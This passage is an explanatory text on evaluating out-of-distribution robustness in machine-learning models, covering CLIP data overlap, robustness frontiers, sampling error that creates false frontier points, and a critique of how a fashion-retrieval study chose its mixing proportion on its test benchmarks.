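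Pretraining on web images raises a further question, whether the "OOD" test sets are OOD at all. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suspects that overlap between CLIP's pretraining data and the test sets explains its results on natural shifts. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's images do. CLIP lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet networks of similar performance.
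- *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on either natural images or renditions such as drawings, but not both. Its performance on the missing kind then fell to about the level of ImageNet networks.

These results are compatible if CLIP needs training images in the same style as the test images, but not close matches to them. In that case, sketches are not a new distribution for the original CLIP in the way they are for a network trained on ImageNet, and comparing the two does not test how accurate either model is on an unfamiliar style.

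Sometimes the line relating ID to OOD accuracy fits too poorly to serve as a baseline, so a model's distance from it is not very informative. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks with many of their weights removed. For one common removal method, ID accuracy explained 96% of the variation in accuracy on brightened images but only 16% on images with Gaussian noise. On some corruptions, different architectures also followed different lines.

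Mismatched labels also distort the measure. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports negative average effective robustness in every case, and attributes this to fine-tuning datasets that lack some of the classes in the OOD tests, such as ImageNet-R with 200 classes and ImageNet-Sketch with 1,000.

### A measured frontier is a lower bound

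Apart from measurement error, a measured frontier is a lower bound on the true frontier for the same class of models. Each model on it shows that a combination of ID and OOD accuracy is possible, but there may be better models that the researchers did not find.

A single model is enough to show that a new method dominates earlier ones, but showing that developers must give up ID accuracy to gain OOD accuracy requires an argument about every model in the class. Such an argument was possible in the shape-and-colour example because there were only four rules and their random mixtures, whereas a large network has too many possible weight settings to list.

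Training on a new dataset can produce models that the old one could not. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that training on more diverse data was the only technique that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that CLIP generalised better to new kinds of image after training on diverse styles than after training on natural images alone. But more data does not guarantee greater robustness, since one network that Taori and colleagues tested was trained on 300 million images and was still 0.23 points below the ImageNet-V2 trend.

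Extra data can make a model worse on both distributions. In *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, Xue and Xu (2026) fine-tuned a network that finds product photographs from written descriptions. They measured recall, the share of relevant products that appear in the first ten results. Adding about 733,000 outside examples to one training set lowered recall from 0.741 to 0.735 on their own catalogue and from 0.247 to 0.239 on another. These differences are small, but they report the same pattern in more than eight experiments. Such a result cannot worsen the combined frontier of models from both training sets, because the developer still has the earlier model.

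Knowledge of the task can also move a frontier. The best published methods for Camelyon17 use such knowledge to beat every model on the frontier that Teney and colleagues measured.

### A third distribution

A model's accuracy on two distributions does not limit its accuracy on a third unless some assumption links them, such as that the third is a mixture of the other two. The CLIP and Noisy Student networks in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* show how much the choice of test can matter. ImageNet-C adds artificial defects such as noise and blur to ImageNet pictures.

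| Test set | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 87.7% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 61.0% | 83.9% |

Neither Noisy Student nor CLIP dominates the other on ImageNet and ImageNet-R, but Noisy Student dominates CLIP on ImageNet and ImageNet-C. Researchers who tested only on ImageNet and ImageNet-C would discard CLIP, even though it is 13 points more accurate than Noisy Student on ImageNet-R.

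Among models with robustness training or extra data, Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Models can also rank differently on different natural variations. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP networks trained on the LAION dataset were more robust to variation in shape than those trained on WIT, but less robust to variation in background and pose.

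An OOD test may also fail to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) studied datasets that researchers use as OOD tests for question answering and found that they differed greatly in how well they revealed shortcuts. Many shortcuts worked in both the training and the test data, so a model that relies on them can still do well on such a test.

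Claims of robustness to different shifts are hard to compare. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) surveyed work on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. No two papers used the same combination of OOD datasets, and 54% tested only one type of shift.

### How sampling error creates false frontier points

A test set is a sample, so measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by chance. For a model with a true accuracy of 75% and a test set of 1,000 independent items, the standard error is

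$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.014,$$

or about 1.4 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If 100 models are all 75% accurate and their errors of measurement are independent, the best will therefore appear about 3.4 points better than it is.

The same chance errors can create a whole frontier. Suppose the 100 models have a true accuracy of 75% on both ID and OOD data, so the true frontier is a single point. Rank them by measured ID accuracy. The model in position $k$ is on the measured frontier only if it has the highest measured OOD accuracy among the first $k$ models, which has probability $1/k$. Ignoring ties, the expected number of models on the frontier is

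$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots + \frac1{100} \approx 5.2.$$

Among undominated models, higher ID accuracy always comes with lower OOD accuracy. The plot will therefore seem to show a trade-off among about five equally good models.

Models tend to fail on the same difficult items, so their measurement errors are correlated. If the correlation between every pair is 0.75, the expected lead of the best model halves to 1.7 points. The expected number of false frontier points doesn't change, because the shared part of the error moves every model by the same amount.

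### Separate tests, joint intervals and repeated seeds

The simplest remedy is to choose the frontier models on one test set and measure them on another. In the example, the winner's 3.4-point lead on average disappears on the second set, because its luck on the first has no effect on new items.

Confidence intervals have to allow for the number of accuracies in the comparison. With 100 models and two distributions there are 200 accuracies, so about ten of their unadjusted 95% intervals would miss the true value. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among all 200 widens each interval to about ±5.0 points. If the developer first uses separate data to narrow the list to five models, the intervals shrink to about ±3.8 points.

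A model's two intervals form a rectangle in the plot of ID and OOD accuracy. If one model's rectangle lies entirely above and to the right of another's, the data support a claim of dominance. If the rectangles overlap, the models may still differ, and comparing their answers item by item is often more informative. Suppose that on 1,000 items, only the first model is right on 30 and only the second is right on 20. The difference in accuracy is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 1.9 points.

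The baseline for effective robustness is uncertain too. Taori and colleagues plot a 99.5% interval for each model's accuracy. They also refit the baseline on 1,000 random resamples of the models to obtain a 95% band around it. A model slightly above the baseline but inside that band gives little evidence of effective robustness.

None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. A large test set can show that one network is better than another, but a claim about a training method needs several runs with different random seeds. On Camelyon17, networks with the same ID accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy. A researcher with only one of those networks could not have learned how unusual it was by testing it on more images.

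### A mixing proportion chosen on the test benchmarks

Xue and Xu's fashion-retrieval report is a recent example of selection on test data. They interpolated between the weights of a pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on their own product catalogue. They tried ten mixing proportions, chose 0.4 because it gave the largest minimum lead over the baselines across all their benchmarks, and reported results on the same benchmarks. Each figure below is recall in the first ten results, over 2,000 queries.

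| Benchmark | Best baseline | Chosen mixture | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own catalogue, long queries | 0.765 | 0.795 | 0.030 |
| Own catalogue, short queries | 0.675 | 0.738 | 0.063 |
| H&M | 0.120 | 0.136 | 0.016 |
| Fashion200k | 0.283 | 0.286 | 0.003 |

Xue and Xu defend choosing a proportion of 0.4 on two grounds. They consider the risk of overfitting minimal because the two networks at the ends are fixed and the proportion is a single number. Any proportion from 0.3 to 0.6 also beats every baseline, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.4.

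This is good evidence that the improvement does not come entirely from selection. Neighbouring mixtures are similar networks, so ten of them offer far fewer chances of a lucky result than ten independent ones. An even mixture also lies inside the successful range, and a developer could choose it without looking at any benchmark.

The defence is weaker for the small lead on Fashion200k. Xue and Xu's rule maximises the smallest lead, which is this one, so it is the one that selection is most likely to have inflated. The range from 0.3 to 0.6 comes from the same benchmarks, so it is not an independent check. Xue and Xu also set the strength of a training penalty for the fine-tuned network after comparing OOD results, so that network was not entirely fixed beforehand. They report no confidence interval for the lead. It is at least two standard errors only if the difference in recall between the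 two models has a standard deviation of about 0.07 or less across queries.

The lead also depends on new relevance labels. Under the public labels for Fashion200k, the best baseline was 2.7 points ahead. Xue and Xu had a language model regrade the search results after it had rated only 37.5% of the public query-image pairs as clearly relevant. The same procedure did not change the order of the main models on the other two benchmarks, which supports the relabeling. But the only judge was the language model that had written the training queries.

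Choosing the proportion on 1,000 of the queries and reporting results on the other 1,000 would have removed the bias from that choice without any new training. With half as many test queries, though, a lead of 0.003 would be even harder to distinguish from chance.

### What a sound claim must state

A claim of robustness needs enough detail for someone else to check it:

- The model class, including the training data and any knowledge of the task. "No mixture of these two networks does better" is a much weaker claim than "no network does better".
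- The distributions, by name, and which meaning of "more robust" applies to them. A claim of effective robustness also needs the baseline models and the ID test set.
- The selection data, meaning everything the researchers used to choose settings, training length and mixing proportions, and whether the final results come from different data.
- The uncertainty, with the size of each test set, the number of training runs and intervals that allow for the number of comparisons.
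- The compute, including how many models the researchers trained for each method and how much the final model costs to run. If all the models are equally good and have independent errors on 1,000 test items, the best of 100 will appear about 1.8 points better than the best of 5.
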